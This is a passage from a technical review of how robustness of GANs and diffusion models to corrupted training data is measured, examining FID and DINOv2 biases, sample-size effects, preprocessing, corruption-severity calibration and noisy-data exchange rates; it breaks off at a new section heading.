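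If slight noise lowers FID against clean images, a model that reproduces the noise in its training data can score better than one that removes it.

Jeevan and colleagues propose a score that uses normalising flows instead of a pretrained extractor. Normalising flows are generative models that can calculate the exact probability of an image. They train one flow on real images and another on generated images, then measure how much the two disagree about the probability of each image. The score rose steadily as noise increased on CIFAR-10. But they advise caution when using it to evaluate normalising flows, so it may have its own bias towards an architecture.

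Carefully chosen damage can improve FID even when it is plainly visible. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept a trained generator fixed and searched for a single noise pattern that would improve its FID when added to every image. The pattern left visible artefacts but lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Ordinary camera noise is unlikely to match such a pattern, so the result doesn't show how often FID fails to register visible damage.

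### Is DINOv2 a better choice?

The human ratings collected by Stein and colleagues are a good reason to prefer DINOv2 for judging realism on ordinary photographs. But DINOv2 is a family of networks, and they don't give fully consistent results. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a dataset of 100 million training images, compares eight versions by using each to score five generative models trained on ImageNet. The versions come in four sizes, each with and without registers, which are extra tokens that reduce artefacts in the features.

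The mean correlation between the scores of two versions of DINOv2 was 0.847. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all versions rank the models identically, was 0.795. Chandrasegaran and colleagues call this strong agreement. However, a W of 0.795 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.77 between two versions, and swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in a list of five gives 0.80 (own calculation). The order of two architectures with close scores could therefore change with the version of DINOv2. Distances were also consistently lower with registers at three of the four sizes, so a drop measured with one version isn't comparable to a drop measured with another.

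In some tests, Fréchet distance matched human ratings better with Inception-v3 than with DINOv2. *Anomaly Score* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2023) used the human ratings from Stein and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and FFHQ. Across all three datasets, the correlation between Fréchet distance and human error was −0.71 with Inception-v3 and −0.54 with DINOv2, where −1 would be ideal.

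This is weaker evidence against DINOv2 than it seems, because the calculation mixes datasets. A correlation across datasets depends partly on whether scores are higher on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, which is irrelevant to ranking models on one dataset. Hwang and colleagues themselves preferred DINOv2 for their main comparison because Inception-v3 had performed poorly on ImageNet.

The other case comes from medicine. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) generated 275,472 images of skin lesions with a diffusion model, using 16 combinations of training checkpoint and guidance strength. For each metric, they took the combination with the best score, trained classifiers on its images and tested them on real photographs. They rated the classifiers on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to finding all the cases of each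 disease.

With Swin-B, a Transformer, as the classifier, the settings selected using Inception-v3 scored 0.511, those selected using DINOv2 scored 0.485, and a random selection from the whole pool scored 0.475. With ResNet-50, the results for the two extractors were too close to separate. The selected settings used the same checkpoint and differed only in guidance (1.0 against 1.5), so the result depends on a single pair of settings. The scores measure how useful the images are for training, which need not match how realistic they look.

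Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, scored retinal images from StyleGAN3 and two diffusion models with seven metrics, based on Inception-v3, CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained on retinal images. The metrics mostly ranked the models alike, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.7 in 78% of the comparisons between two metrics. At first sight, this suggests that the choice of extractor hardly matters.

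But Wu and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for each of the three generators, using different checkpoints of the GAN or different numbers of denoising steps. The GAN's checkpoints ranged in FID from 194 to 6, a difference in quality that almost any extractor should detect. Two extractors can give the same ranking of GAN checkpoints but different rankings of a GAN against a diffusion model. The metrics also often failed to predict which synthetic images would help with classification or segmentation.

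The Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 also gives more weight to realism than to variety, according to Stein and colleagues. When they used strong guidance with one diffusion model, its images were visibly less varied, but it still scored very well. The distance might therefore understate the damage if corrupted data made a GAN produce much the same image repeatedly.

The other weakness arises because many self-supervised networks learn to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. Stein and colleagues warn that this makes the features less sensitive to those alterations. An extractor trained with blurred copies may therefore underestimate blur as a corruption. In Stein and colleagues' tests, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, such as MAE (masked autoencoder), gave more weight to textures and other fine detail, so they may be a useful second check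 on noise and blur.

### Averaging over several extractors

Instead of choosing one extractor, researchers can combine several. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that real ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, although people can still tell their images from real ones. For each extractor φ, Yang and colleagues therefore divide a model's distance by the distance of real validation images:

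FDr_φ = FD_φ(generated, training) / FD_φ(validation, training).

A value of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as new real images are. The division is necessary because raw distances can differ by orders of magnitude between extractors. The ratio averaged 1.89 over six extractors for the paper's best model, so the six together still detect a gap that FID misses.

When training data is corrupted, the choice of validation images for the denominator depends on the target. Under the clean target, both conditions should use clean images to keep the scale fixed. Under the corrupted target, each condition needs validation images with its own corruption, so that a perfect learner would score about 1 in both.

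An average can also hide disagreement between extractors. Suppose that training on noisy data raises a model's score (lower is better) from 2 to 3 on five extractors and from 2 to 20 on a sixth that is very sensitive to noise. Its average rises from 2 to 5.8. A second model that goes from 2 to 5 on all six has a better average, 5, even though it does worse than the first model on five of the six. Publishing the change on each extractor would show this.

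### Models trained to lower the distance

Yang and colleagues train models using the Fréchet distance, which was long used only to test finished models. Calculating the distance reliably takes tens of thousands of images, far more than a model can learn from in one step. Their method therefore stores the features of recently generated images, calculates the distance from all of them, and updates the model using only the newest batch. With Inception-v3 as the extractor, a generator that makes each image in one step reached an FID of 0.72. Models trained with more modern extractors had worse FIDs but produced better-looking images.

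Training a model on the distance from one extractor can improve its score on that extractor but worsen its score on another, which Gao and colleagues call Fréchet hacking. They continued training a model on the Inception distance from step 50,000 to step 75,000. Its distance ratio improved by 29.4% for Inception-v3 but worsened by 8.5% for CLIP, which was not used in the training.

Gao and colleagues address this by adding an extractor that keeps learning. It is trained to maximize the distance between real and generated images, while the generator is trained to reduce it, much as in a GAN. The extractor could increase the distance just by scaling up all its features, so they rescale the features to keep the spread of those from real images constant. Adding this extractor lowered the averaged ratios by 32% to 41% compared with training on fixed extractors alone.

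If only one of the architectures being compared has had such training, its clean FID exaggerates its quality. Its robustness drop is then hard to interpret, because corruption may affect the part of the score gained from that training differently from the rest. Scores based on DINOv2 features can also be distorted this way. Chandrasegaran and colleagues strongly discourage training with DINOv2 features for their benchmark and require anyone who does so to disclose it.

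Picking the checkpoint or guidance strength with the best FID is a milder version of the same problem. Scores are more trustworthy if they come from an extractor that was not used for training or selection.

### How the number of images affects the distance

Even with an ideal extractor, the Fréchet distance comes out too high when calculated from a limited number of images. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared two sets of real CIFAR-10 images. The FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000, although the true distance is zero. The excess is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images. With 5,000 images in each set, it would be about 10 points (own calculation), which is large compared with a 5-point difference between architectures.

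An excess that is the same for every model would cancel out in a comparison. Chong and Forsyth drew attention to this bias in 2020, and Jeevan and colleagues note that it can depend on the model. The formula for a single feature shows why. If one calculates the mean and standard deviation from n generated images and knows those of the reference set exactly, the average excess is approximately

σg²/n + σr · σg/(2n).

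Suppose clean photographs have a standard deviation of σr = 2 on the invented brightness feature. The excess is then 6/n for a model whose images also have a standard deviation of 2, and 2/n for a model whose images have a standard deviation of 1 (own calculation). So if corruption reduces the variety of a GAN's images but not a diffusion model's, it also reduces the GAN's excess and makes the GAN look slightly more robust than it is.

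With one feature the excess is tiny, but Inception-v3 has 2,048 features, so there are about two million variances and covariances to estimate. DINOv2 has this problem too. Chandrasegaran and colleagues measured the distance between samples of real images and a test set of one million.

| Fréchet distance between real images | 50,000 images | 200,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
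| Inception-v3 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| DINOv2 | 7.44 | 2.37 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

The two rows have different scales, so the higher numbers for DINOv2 don't mean it is less reliable. For both extractors, over 99% of the distance at 50,000 images comes from the covariances rather than the means (own calculation).

Using the same number of images for every model and condition is necessary, but it doesn't remove bias that depends on the model. Chong and Forsyth correct for this bias by calculating FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to infinitely many images. Plotting Chen's two values for real CIFAR-10 images against 1/n and extending the line to 1/n = 0 gives 0.05 (own calculation), very close to the correct value.

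### Resizing and compression

Evaluation code usually has to resize images before an extractor can process them, and it may also have saved them as compressed files. Jeevan and colleagues cite 2022 work by Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showing that such steps can change FID significantly. Chandrasegaran and colleagues note that popular Python libraries use different formulas for bicubic resizing, a common method. Two labs can therefore get different scores from identical images if they prepare them differently.

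In most evaluations, processing all images the same way avoids this problem. It is more serious when the corruption being studied is noise, blur or JPEG compression, because the processing can remove or add the damage that the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose the code halves the width and height of a noisy image before passing it to the extractor. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, while keeping one pixel from each block leaves it unchanged (own calculation).

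Blur and compression cause a different problem, because image processing can do similar damage to the clean images. If the code smooths every image, the clean images lose detail that the blurred ones had already lost, so the measured effect of blur shrinks. Saving every image as a JPEG likewise makes clean images more similar to JPEG-damaged ones. If a lab saves its GAN's images as JPEGs but keeps the diffusion model's uncompressed, the GAN's clean score already includes some of the corruption, so its measured drop will probably be too small.

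Parmar and colleagues introduced Clean-FID, which addresses errors from resizing images and rounding pixel values. It makes scores more comparable, but it can't undo lossy compression in the saved images. Labs therefore need to save all samples in a lossless format and use the same resizing method for the samples from both architectures and the reference set.

### What means and covariances leave out

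The Fréchet distance uses only the means and covariances of the features. If brightness in the real photographs follows a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, a model that generates equal numbers of images with brightness 3 and 7 has the same mean and standard deviation. The Fréchet distance on this feature is then zero, even though the model generates no images with the typical brightness of 5.

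Chen produced the same failure with actual images. Starting from random noise, he adjusted the pixels of 512 images until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise but had an FID of 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real images. Part of this advantage comes from the small sample, since the real images had the full sampling error while the noise images had been fitted to the reference values. But a larger sample doesn't solve the problem. With 25,000 samples, features that formed two clusters with the right mean and covariance had an FID of 2.00, compared with 1.99 for real images.

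Wu and colleagues defend FID against a common version of this criticism. They argue that showing features aren't normally distributed isn't enough to discredit it, because the formula is also exact for other distributions with the same kind of elliptical shape. They are right, but a distribution with two clusters doesn't have such a shape. Chen, however, built his examples to make FID misleading, and a real model would rarely match all means and covariances while being wrong in other ways.

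A more likely problem in corruption experiments is that the distance doesn't show the direction of an error. If the real images have a standard deviation of 2, models with standard deviations of 1 and 3 are both at a distance of 1. The first might be a GAN that produces too little variety, and the second a diffusion model that produces noisy images. If their FIDs rose equally, the two models would look equally robust.

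Chen's alternative, ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic), distinguishes too little spread in the generated images from too much. It measures how similar the real images are to one another and how similar the generated ones are, then pools the images and shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to find out what differences would arise by chance. ZID indicates too little spread if the generated images are unusually similar to one another, and too much if they are unusually different. When Chen increased the guidance of a diffusion model, ZID showed a change from too much spread to too little. ZID still depends on a feature extractor, and its scores are comparable only if the number of images and the processing are the same.

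### Splitting the distance into directions

A rise in FID also doesn't reveal which features changed. Lee and Kim solve this by splitting the Fréchet distance into parts. They treat it as the cost of moving the reference features x to the positions of the generated ones. The cheapest way of doing this for two bell curves is

T(x) = μg + A · (x − μr),

where the matrix A reshapes the spread of the reference features into that of the generated ones. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of these moves. For a direction w in the feature space, given as a vector of length 1, the directional Fréchet distance counts only the part of each move along w:

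FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²].

E is the average over the reference Gaussian. The directional distances along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance.

Lee and Kim used this to explain Lee and Pak's finding that FID rises on COCO as extra denoising steps improve the images. At 50 steps, a single direction accounted for 24.0% of the FID. They interpreted it by comparing it with concepts, such as brightness, that they had defined with the help of CLIP. The direction ran mostly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. When they repeated the calculation for the other numbers of steps, keeping the directions fixed, two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along this direction, because the generated images became simpler than the photographs in COCO. With DINOv2 features, the largest direction at 50 steps also represented simple composition.

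The same method could show whether corruption changes two architectures in the same way, although Lee and Kim did not test this. A researcher could first compare clean real images with foggy versions of them to find the directions in which fog moves the features. They could then use the same directions to split each architecture's distance to the clean reference set, with and without fog in the training data.

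| Invented example, distance to clean images | Along the fog directions | Along all others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, clean training data | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| GAN, foggy training data | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Diffusion, clean training data | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Diffusion, foggy training data | 11 | 4 | 15 |

Both totals rise by 10, but for different reasons. The diffusion model learned to draw fog and otherwise generates images as well as before, which is close to what a perfect learner would do. The GAN learned little of the fog but got worse in other ways, perhaps by losing variety. Correcting for fog might restore the diffusion model's images but would do little for the GAN's.

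Directional distances are squared, so they don't show whether two models moved to the same side. One also has to compare the means and spreads along each direction, as Lee and Kim did for the three largest. The results still depend on the extractor. In another experiment, Lee and Kim examined real videos with a distortion that changed from frame to frame and made the picture flicker. The directions related to flicker made up more of the distance than those related to the appearance of single frames when the features came from VideoMAE-v2, which learned from videos without labels, but less when they came from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions.

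## Is the same severity level the same amount of corruption?

Many severity levels for image corruption come from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich built to measure how well classifiers handle damaged photographs (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the settings in advance and did not tie them to a measured amount of damage. They say only that the corruptions range from negligible to "pulverizing". All seven corruptions in *Diffusion-C* also appear in ImageNet-C, though spatter is one of four extras outside the main 15. But ImageNet-C is meant for testing trained classifiers, and a setting that makes images hard to classify does not necessarily make them hard for a generative model to learn from.

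Unequal severity levels can confound a comparison of two architectures when researchers average results over several corruptions. They don't affect a comparison on a single corrupted dataset, because both architectures train on the same images.

| Invented example, increase in FID | Noise, level 3 | Fog, level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Diffusion | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| GAN, with thicker fog at level 3 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
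| Diffusion, with thicker fog at level 3 | 4 | 20 | 12 |

The choice of how thick level 3 fog should be can determine which architecture appears more robust. Claims about which corruption is most harmful have the same weakness. Bae and colleagues reported that fog hurts diffusion models most, but without a common scale, their fog may simply have been stronger than their blur.

### Dividing by a reference classifier

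Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their corruptions differ in difficulty. To adjust for this, they divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E(s, c) is the share of images a classifier f gets wrong at level s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_f(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c).

The relative corruption error first subtracts each classifier's error on clean images:

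Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [E_f(s, c) − E_f(clean)] / Σ_s [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

In fog, AlexNet gets 81.9% of images wrong on average over the five severity levels. The newer ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66%, which means its error rate is 66% of AlexNet's, or about 54%. On clean images, AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong and ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong. ResNet-50's relative corruption error, which is its increase in error from clean to foggy images divided by AlexNet's increase, is therefore (54 − 23.9)/(81.9 − 43.5), or about 79%.

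The two formulas can rank models differently. VGG-11, another classifier, has a mean corruption error of 93.5%, better than AlexNet's 100%, but a mean relative corruption error of 123.3%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption lowers its accuracy more.

AlexNet's own errors show how uneven the levels are. The increases are own calculations from the published errors.

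| Corruption | AlexNet's mean error | Increase over clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 48.8 points |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 45.9 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 39.1 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 38.4 |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 35.1 |
| Spatter | 71.8% | 28.3 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 13.0 |

Across the same five severity levels, AlexNet loses almost four times as much accuracy with impulse noise as with brightness. Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's stops the harsher corruptions from dominating the average, but it doesn't make level 3 of one corruption equal to level 3 of another, because the formula adds up the errors at all five levels before dividing.

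The result also depends on using AlexNet as the baseline. By relative corruption error, ResNet-18 is slightly more robust than ResNet-50 (103.9% against 105.0%). If the baseline were ResNet-50's errors instead, the two networks would score the same (own calculation from the rounded values).

### What could serve as a reference for generators?

A fixed, simple generator trained on every corrupted dataset would work badly as a counterpart to AlexNet under the corrupted target, where a generator's score often improves with corruption. In *Diffusion-C*, DDPM's FID on CIFAR-100 fell with all seven corruptions, so dividing by the change in its FID would mean dividing by negative numbers.

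Under the clean target, the corrupted images can serve as the reference. Their FID against the clean images is the perfect-learner baseline, and a model's increase in FID can be expressed as a share of it. For CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.2, *Denoising Score Distillation* reports a baseline of 127.22. At the same noise level, Daras and colleagues report that FID rises from 1.99 to 60.73 with full sampling and to 11.93 with consistency training. These increases are 46% and 8% of the baseline (own calculation, assuming that both papers scale pixels alike and calculate FID in comparable ways).

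This reference doesn't require a trained generator or directly favour any architecture, but it inherits the biases of the feature extractor. If a corruption barely changes Inception-v3's features, the denominator is small, so every model looks fragile.

### Why fog and noise don't share a scale

The same noise setting can produce very different severities in different images. Engineers measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. They usually give it in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. If a photograph's pixels run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.0625/0.01 = 6.25, or 8 decibels. In a misty photograph with a pixel standard deviation of 0.1, the same noise would give a ratio of 1, or 0 decibels.

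Reporting decibels helps only if readers know what counts as signal. Daras and colleagues equate their noise level of 0.2 with about 14.15 decibels. That number equals 10 · log₁₀(1.04/0.04), so they seem to have set the image's variance to 1 and added the noise variance to the numerator. For pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ordinary formula would give 8 decibels (own calculations).

The signal-to-noise ratio is not a reliable scale for fog. Suppose a uniform veil replaces every pixel x with 0.5x + 0.5. In a photograph with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, the mean squared change is 0.078, so treating the change as noise gives a ratio of −1 decibel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.28 gives the same ratio. But subtracting 0.5 and doubling the result removes the veil, whereas no method fully removes the noise. The fog in ImageNet-C is patchier and differs from image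 to image, so it is harder to remove, but the squared change still doesn't measure lost information.

Resolution also affects how much damage a given severity level does. A photograph 224 pixels wide has 64 pixels for every pixel in a 28-pixel-wide image of a digit. Averaging each group of 64 reduces independent noise by a factor of eight, or 18 decibels, and leaves the large shapes intact. The digit image has too few pixels to average this way without losing the digit's shape. Blur that spreads over two pixels covers 7% of the digit image's width, enough to obscure a pen stroke, but under 1% of the photograph's (own calculations).

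The effect of a severity level also depends on what the image shows. Fog lightens the black background that fills most of a handwritten digit image, but it changes a pale sky very little. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that the same increase in brightness hides objects in a bright picture and reveals them in a dark one. In the *Diffusion-C* fog experiment, FID fell on MNIST and rose slightly on CIFAR-10, but "level 5" was not the same amount of corruption for both datasets.

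### A few ruined images or many slightly damaged ones

A dataset in which 10% of the images are ruined can have the same average damage as one in which every image is slightly off, but a larger Fréchet distance from the clean set. Suppose again that the invented brightness feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for clean photographs. Brightening every image by 1 moves the mean to 6 and leaves the standard deviation at 2, so the distance is 1. Brightening a tenth of the images by 10 also moves the mean to 6, but it raises the standard deviation to 3.6, and the distance is also 3.6.

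The opposite may be true for a model that can learn to compensate for the corruption. Daras and colleagues trained diffusion models on different mixtures of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images, and gave the training algorithm each image's noise level.

| CIFAR-10 training set | Average noise variance per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0 | 1.99 |
| 10% noisy at 0.20 | 0.0040 | 2.06 |
| 90% noisy at 0.20 | 0.0360 | 2.81 |
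| 99% noisy at 0.20 | 0.0396 | 3.53 |
| All noisy at 0.05, full sampling | 0.0025 | 8.78 |
| All noisy at 0.05, consistency training | 0.0025 | 2.82 |

The set with 90% strongly noisy images has 14 times the noise variance of the set with only slightly noisy images (variances and ratio calculated for this report). Yet training on it gave the same FID as training on the slightly noisy set with consistency training, which made training two to three times slower. The network can learn fine detail from the few clean images in the first set, while every image in the second lacks that detail.

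An ordinary model trained without information about which images are noisy has less to gain from the clean ones, so the advantage of having clean images depends partly on the method. Whatever the method, results from tests that vary the corruption rate can't be plotted on the same axis as results from tests that vary the severity.

Text corruption varies in severity as well as rate, since replacing "big" with "large" damages a sentence less than replacing it with a random token does. Most text experiments treat a token as either right or wrong, so they vary only the rate and fix the severity at its maximum.

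### Is any corruption neutral between architectures?

Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, is a special case for diffusion models because their training adds this kind of noise anyway. A training photograph that already contains noise of strength σ_n looks like a clean one partway through the usual noising. The algorithm can add more noise, up to a total strength of σ_t, and train the network to remove only the addition. Daras and colleagues convert the result into an estimate of the clean image with a formula from earlier work:

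E[x₀ | x_t] = σ_t²/(σ_t² − σ_n²) · E[x_n | x_t] − σ_n²/(σ_t² − σ_n²) · x_t.

Here x_t is the image with all the noise, E[x_n | x_t] is the network's estimate of the training photograph, and E[x₀ | x_t] is the estimate of the clean image behind it. With σ_n = 0.2 and σ_t = 0.4, the two factors are 4/3 and 1/3. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and the network estimates 0.6 for the training photograph, the clean estimate is 4/3 · 0.6 − 1/3 · 0.9 = 0.5, which extends the network's correction by a third.

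With enough noisy images, a diffusion model can therefore learn everything it needs at noise levels above σ_n. Clean images mainly help below σ_n, which is why a few of them make such a large difference.

This makes Gaussian noise easy to correct for, but it doesn't make diffusion models robust to it. Ordinary diffusion training doesn't use the formula, so the model learns to reproduce the noise. The formula also requires a known noise strength, and AmbientGAN provides a correction for GANs when the noise is known. So a comparison on Gaussian noise favours diffusion if only the diffusion model is corrected.

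*Ambient Diffusion Omni* tests whether the method extends to other corruptions. It adds Gaussian noise to clean and damaged images until a classifier can hardly tell them apart. Above that noise level, the damaged images can be used in training as if they were clean. The paper tests this on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the images blurred.

| Standard deviation of the blur | Equivalent noise level, on average | FID, all images treated as clean | FID, *Ambient Diffusion Omni* |
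|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.93 | 28.26 | 6.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.84 | 45.32 | 6.16 |

Blur takes relatively little Gaussian noise to hide because it removes fine detail, which the noise drowns out first. Fog, colour shifts and reduced contrast change large areas of the image and take much more noise to hide. In the extreme, so much noise is needed that nothing useful remains, and the method amounts to discarding the damaged images. Diffusion models with this correction should therefore cope better with blur than with fog. This cannot explain why Bae and colleagues found fog so harmful, because their models had no correction and were meant to reproduce the fog.

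Errors affect autoregressive models differently, because a wrong token is first a bad target and then part of the context for the tokens after it. Peng and Jin's GPT-2 experiment corrupted only the targets, so it did not test the effect of corrupted context. Cutting off the ends of texts would do little harm to such a model, since each remaining token still has its full preceding context. Text with known gaps would suit a diffusion language model better, because it is trained to fill gaps. Neither prediction comes from an experiment, but they suggest that the choice of how to delete words could favour either architecture.

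Probably no corruption is neutral between architectures. A ranking is more convincing if it holds for several corruptions that resemble the training tasks of different architectures. If a ranking is based on only one corruption, the conclusion should state which one.

### When a little corruption helps

Slight corruption can improve a model's scores, even when the reference images are clean. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 diffusion models on ImageNet with class labels or on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They replaced up to 20% of the labels with random classes, or swapped captions between images. As the corruption rate rose, almost every score first improved and then got worse. Models trained with up to 7.5% corruption had better FIDs and produced more varied images than models trained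 on clean data.

The effect appeared with two architectures and also when a language model rewrote the captions to be wrong. Chen and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution and random noise of strength γ perturbs the labels. They prove that slight noise keeps the model from fitting its training images too closely. The noise reduces the squared distance to the true distribution by at least on the order of γ²·d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training images in the class. This holds only if γ is no larger than about 1/√n, so the guaranteed benefit shrinks quickly as classes get bigger.

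They then left the labels correct and added noise to their embeddings. On ImageNet, this improved the FID of a latent diffusion model from 9.44 to 6.91, and that of a Transformer-based diffusion model from 6.76 to 5.51. Adding noise to the images instead hardly helped (9.18 and 6.75).

These results don't contradict Peng and Jin's experiments, in which agreement with the requested class fell, because FID doesn't measure that agreement. Chen and colleagues generated all their images with guidance, which reduces variety. Slight corruption may partly restore that variety. If so, the benefit of corruption would be smaller without guidance.

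These are all diffusion models, so it is unknown whether GANs or autoregressive models would benefit too. A comparison at 5% corruption might show diffusion improving and a GAN getting worse, while one at 20% might show both getting worse. The dip in the diffusion model's curve would not be visible from either rate alone.

### How many noisy images replace a clean one?

Daras and colleagues propose measuring the damage from noise by the number of clean images a noisy dataset is equivalent to, instead of in FID points. They give a clean image a value of 1 and a noisy one a value of c, then compare pairs of training sets to estimate c. On CIFAR-10, training on 90% of the images, all clean, gave an FID of 2.07. Training on the full set, with 30% of the images clean and 70% noisy (noise level 0.2), gave 2.42. The smaller clean set gave the better FID, so 0.9 ≥ 0.3 + 0.7c, and c is at most 6/7.

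From many such comparisons, they conclude that replacing one clean image takes 1.5 to 1.75 noisy images at a noise level of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and ImageNet. At 0.05, it takes 1.17 to 1.25 noisy images on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ, and 1.125 to 1.17 on ImageNet.

The published scores support the range at 0.2 for CelebA-HQ and ImageNet, but not for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, training on half the dataset, all clean, gave an FID of 2.40, better than the 2.81 from training on the full dataset with a tenth clean and the rest noisy. If a noisy image is worth c clean ones, then 0.5 ≥ 0.1 + 0.9c, so replacing a clean image takes at least 2.25 noisy ones. Training on 30% of the dataset, all clean, gave an FID of 3.99, worse than 2.81, so by the same method replacing a clean image takes at most 4.5 noisy ones (own calculations). The exchange rate therefore depends on the dataset.

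The exchange rate of 1.75 noisy images to 1 clean image also breaks down when there are no clean images left. At that rate, a fully noisy CIFAR-10 would be worth 57% of a clean one. The best FID from training on it was 11.93, which puts its worth between 10% and 30% (own calculation). The theory in the same paper predicts this drop. For a mixture of k Gaussians, the value of noisy examples falls as 1/σ⁴ for finding the rough structure, but as 1/σ^(4k−2) for the details, where the best examples have a σ of 1. With ten Gaussians and a σ of 1.2, it takes about two noisy examples to replace one of the best for the rough structure and about a thousand for the details (own calculation).

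One advantage of the exchange rate over FID increases for comparing architectures is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so taking the square root of every FID would leave it unchanged. If a GAN needed three noisy images to replace a clean one and a diffusion model needed two, those numbers would be directly comparable even if the GAN started from a much worse FID. However, Daras and colleagues did not include GANs, and the method takes a lot of compute because it involves training many models (they trained more than 80).

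### Ways to calibrate severity

Shen and colleagues calibrate severity by the information lost. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives in the corrupted version, and define visual change as 1 − VIF, with a minimum of 0. A value of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means that nothing is left. The five levels of ImageNet-C cover from 33% of this range (for motion and glass blur) to 59% (for brightness). Its Gaussian noise is almost entirely in the upper half, so the benchmark hardly tests mild Gaussian noise.

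Because of this gap, two versions of a classifier trained on stylised pictures swapped ranks on Gaussian noise when Shen and colleagues averaged accuracy over the whole range. VIF relies on its built-in model of vision to capture the information that matters, and it doesn't work for geometric changes such as stretching.

How well people recognize corrupted images is a more direct measure of corruption. Shen and colleagues showed images for a fifth of a second to 7,718 online participants, who chose among 16 categories. At the same VIF, people did about equally well with four types of noise. At high noise levels, however, neural networks coped better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, and the best of them beat people once about 85% of the visual information was gone. Two corruptions that are equally hard for people can therefore leave a generative model different amounts of information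 to learn from.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) introduced a second set of ImageNet corruptions, with levels set so that a standard classifier made about as many mistakes as on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 58.1%). The two sets were still not equally hard for other classifiers. The error rate of a classifier trained with patches of Gaussian noise rose from 49.3% on ImageNet-C to 56.6% on the new set, while that of one trained with AutoAugment, a broader mix of altered images, rose only from 55.0% to 55.7%. The first classifier therefore did better on ImageNet-C, and the second did better on the new set. Matching the average damage to one model doesn't guarantee a match for a model with different training, let alone a different architecture.

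Mintun and colleagues also measured a perceptual distance between corruptions, using the average change each one causes in a classifier's features. One could set severity levels by the size of this change, or by the Fréchet distance between clean and damaged images. Both methods assume that the feature extractor responds to each corruption in proportion to its importance. Mintun and colleagues found that their distance worked poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies so much between images. Whether two steps in severity are equal also depends on the unit. Doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 and doubling it again to 0.4 are both steps of 6 decibels, but by the scores in *Denoising Score Distillation*, the first adds 53 points of FID and the second adds 78 (own calculation).

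Another option is the equivalent noise level from *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, but it measures severity using the diffusion process itself. It rates fog as very severe because fog is hard to hide with Gaussian noise, so the rating is weak evidence of how hard fog is for a GAN.

Since these measures disagree, it is safer to train at several levels and report the results at each one. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* compares two ways of handling blurred data. Discarding the blurred images and training only on the clean tenth of the data gave an FID of 8.79. Training on all the images as if they were clean gave 2.47 at a blur of 0.4 but 11.42 at a blur of 0.6. The better method therefore depended on the blur level, which an experiment at only one of these levels would not have shown.

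Some conclusions from a curve don't depend on how the severity levels are calibrated. If a GAN's score worsens less than a diffusion model's at every level of fog, renumbering the levels can't change that. Curves that cross will also still cross. But an average over the levels can change, because stretching the mild end of the scale gives mild fog more weight. If the curves cross, recalibration alone can therefore reverse which model does better on average.

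## Is a difference due to the architecture, the training recipe or one lucky run?

Two labs can use the same architecture, data, corruption and score and still get different results, because their networks start from different random parameters and see the images in a different order. A robustness drop calculated from one clean run and one corrupted run is therefore partly due to chance. It also depends on the training recipe, since each model in a comparison has its own learning rate, training time and loss.

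### How much luck there is in one FID

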